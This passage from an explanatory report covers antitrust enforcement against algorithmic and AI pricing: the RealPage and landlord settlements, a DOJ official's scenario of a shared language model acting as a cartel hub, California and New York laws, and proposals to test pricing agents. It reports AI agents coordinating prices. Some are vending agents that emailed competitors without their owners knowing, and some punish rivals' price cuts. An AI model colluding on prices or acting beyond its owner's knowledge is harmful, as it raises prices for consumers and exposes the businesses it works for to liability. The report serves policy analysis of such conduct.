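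The settlement lets RealPage keep selling pricing software but, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), stops the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. Under the main terms listed by Glad, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

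Landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports, and a judge approved its separate federal settlement in March 2026. A judge approved LivCor's settlement with nine states, also for $7 million, in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

These are all civil cases. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*, the Antitrust Division considered criminal charges over rental software but decided against them. The firm adds that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because a 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal.

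European courts have also treated a vendor as the link between rivals. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message through the system saying that it was capping their discounts. The Court of Justice held that national courts may presume that agencies took part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message and didn't distance themselves from it.

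### A language model as the hub

Glad also discussed a language model as the hub, while stressing that he wasn't previewing a charging theory. In his example, two competitors adopt the same model, give it confidential price and capacity data, and follow its recommendations. He would ask whether each firm understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. He noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, under their published terms. Competitors who know this and keep entering confidential data could make the model their hub.

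Most experiments in which the agents can't communicate lack this link. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the agents ran on the same model but saw only posted prices, and the researchers kept their queries out of the model's training data. Two shops that independently choose the same model share its tendencies, such as avoiding price wars, but they haven't agreed to anything.

Keppo and colleagues say their data experiment supports the RealPage settlement, since prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. But they hid posted prices, which are public in most markets, while the settlement restricts non-public information. In a July 2026 filing in the same litigation, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) specifies that selling information by subscription doesn't in itself make it non-public. So a firm could probably buy its agent a live feed of rivals' posted prices without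 using the kind of data these settlements restrict.

To judge intent, Glad looks at who chose to use the system and what that person knew, and he warned companies that "the model did it" is no defence. That covers an executive who uses an agent to form a cartel. It is less clear how it applies to a shop owner who never read the emails their agent sent to competitors on its own, as the vending agents did.

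Investigators may find these cases easier to prove than traditional cartels. Glad pointed out that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, and that engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all know how the software works. Any of them could claim a whistleblower reward, and the Antitrust Division paid its first, of $1 million, in January 2026. But logs of an agent's private reasoning need careful reading, because a note about avoiding a price war isn't a message to a rival, and models that write such notes often don't price accordingly.

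### What California changed

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to add rules on any "common pricing algorithm". It defines this as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The bill prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

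The definition isn't limited to confidential data, so it might cover a language model that several shops prompt with one another's posted prices. But the shops would still be liable only if somebody conspired or coerced. New York's legislature went further for housing in 2025, with a law that treats landlords as parties to an illegal agreement if they knowingly set rents through software that coordinates among them.

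### Testing the strategy instead of looking for an agreement

Neither state's law covers two agents that keep prices high just by watching each other. Harrington proposed filling that gap by banning outright any pricing algorithm that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for price cuts. He argues that courts look for messages partly because nobody can observe the strategy in an executive's head. An investigator could test a firm's software, however, by feeding it invented market histories and recording the prices it sets.

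The forced price cuts in Tran and Yu's experiments are close to such a test, and the results suggest that the ban would catch some of the wrong agents. GPT-5.2 would fail because it punished price cuts, although its profits weren't reliably above the competitive level. Qwen3-8B would pass because it barely reacted to them, even though it charged far more than a monopolist would in one version of the market. The investigator would also need to know demand and costs, since a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, but by less.

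A language model's pricing strategy depends on its prompt, and even innocuous wording can change prices, as P1 and P2 did. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, give another example from a small test with Google's Gemini, in which two firms chose quantities of two products for ten rounds. When the prompt asked for efficient decisions, the firms had divided the products completely after two rounds. When it told them to outperform their competitor and use aggressive tactics, they had only partly specialised after five. A lawyer reviewing both prompts would probably have worried about the aggressive one. The word "efficient" may simply suggest that each firm should make one product.

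Tests therefore need to cover the model together with its prompt, notes and data feed. A firm can change any of these in an afternoon, so a regulator that approved the software in March might be looking at a different strategy in April. Harrington's rule would work better as a duty on firms to test each version before using it. Jain and Kiran make a similar recommendation, that firms run simulations with several wordings and disclose their pricing prompts. Even so, a shop owner could be liable for a sentence in a prompt whose effect nobody could have predicted by reading it.

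Enforcers also have to decide which firm to penalize. Lee points out that liability based on conduct may fall on the wrong seller, because the agent that leads prices up tends to earn less than those that follow with slightly lower prices. Damages based on each firm's own overcharge, like those in Garra's experiment, would avoid the need to identify the leader, but only where the regulator can work out the competitive price.
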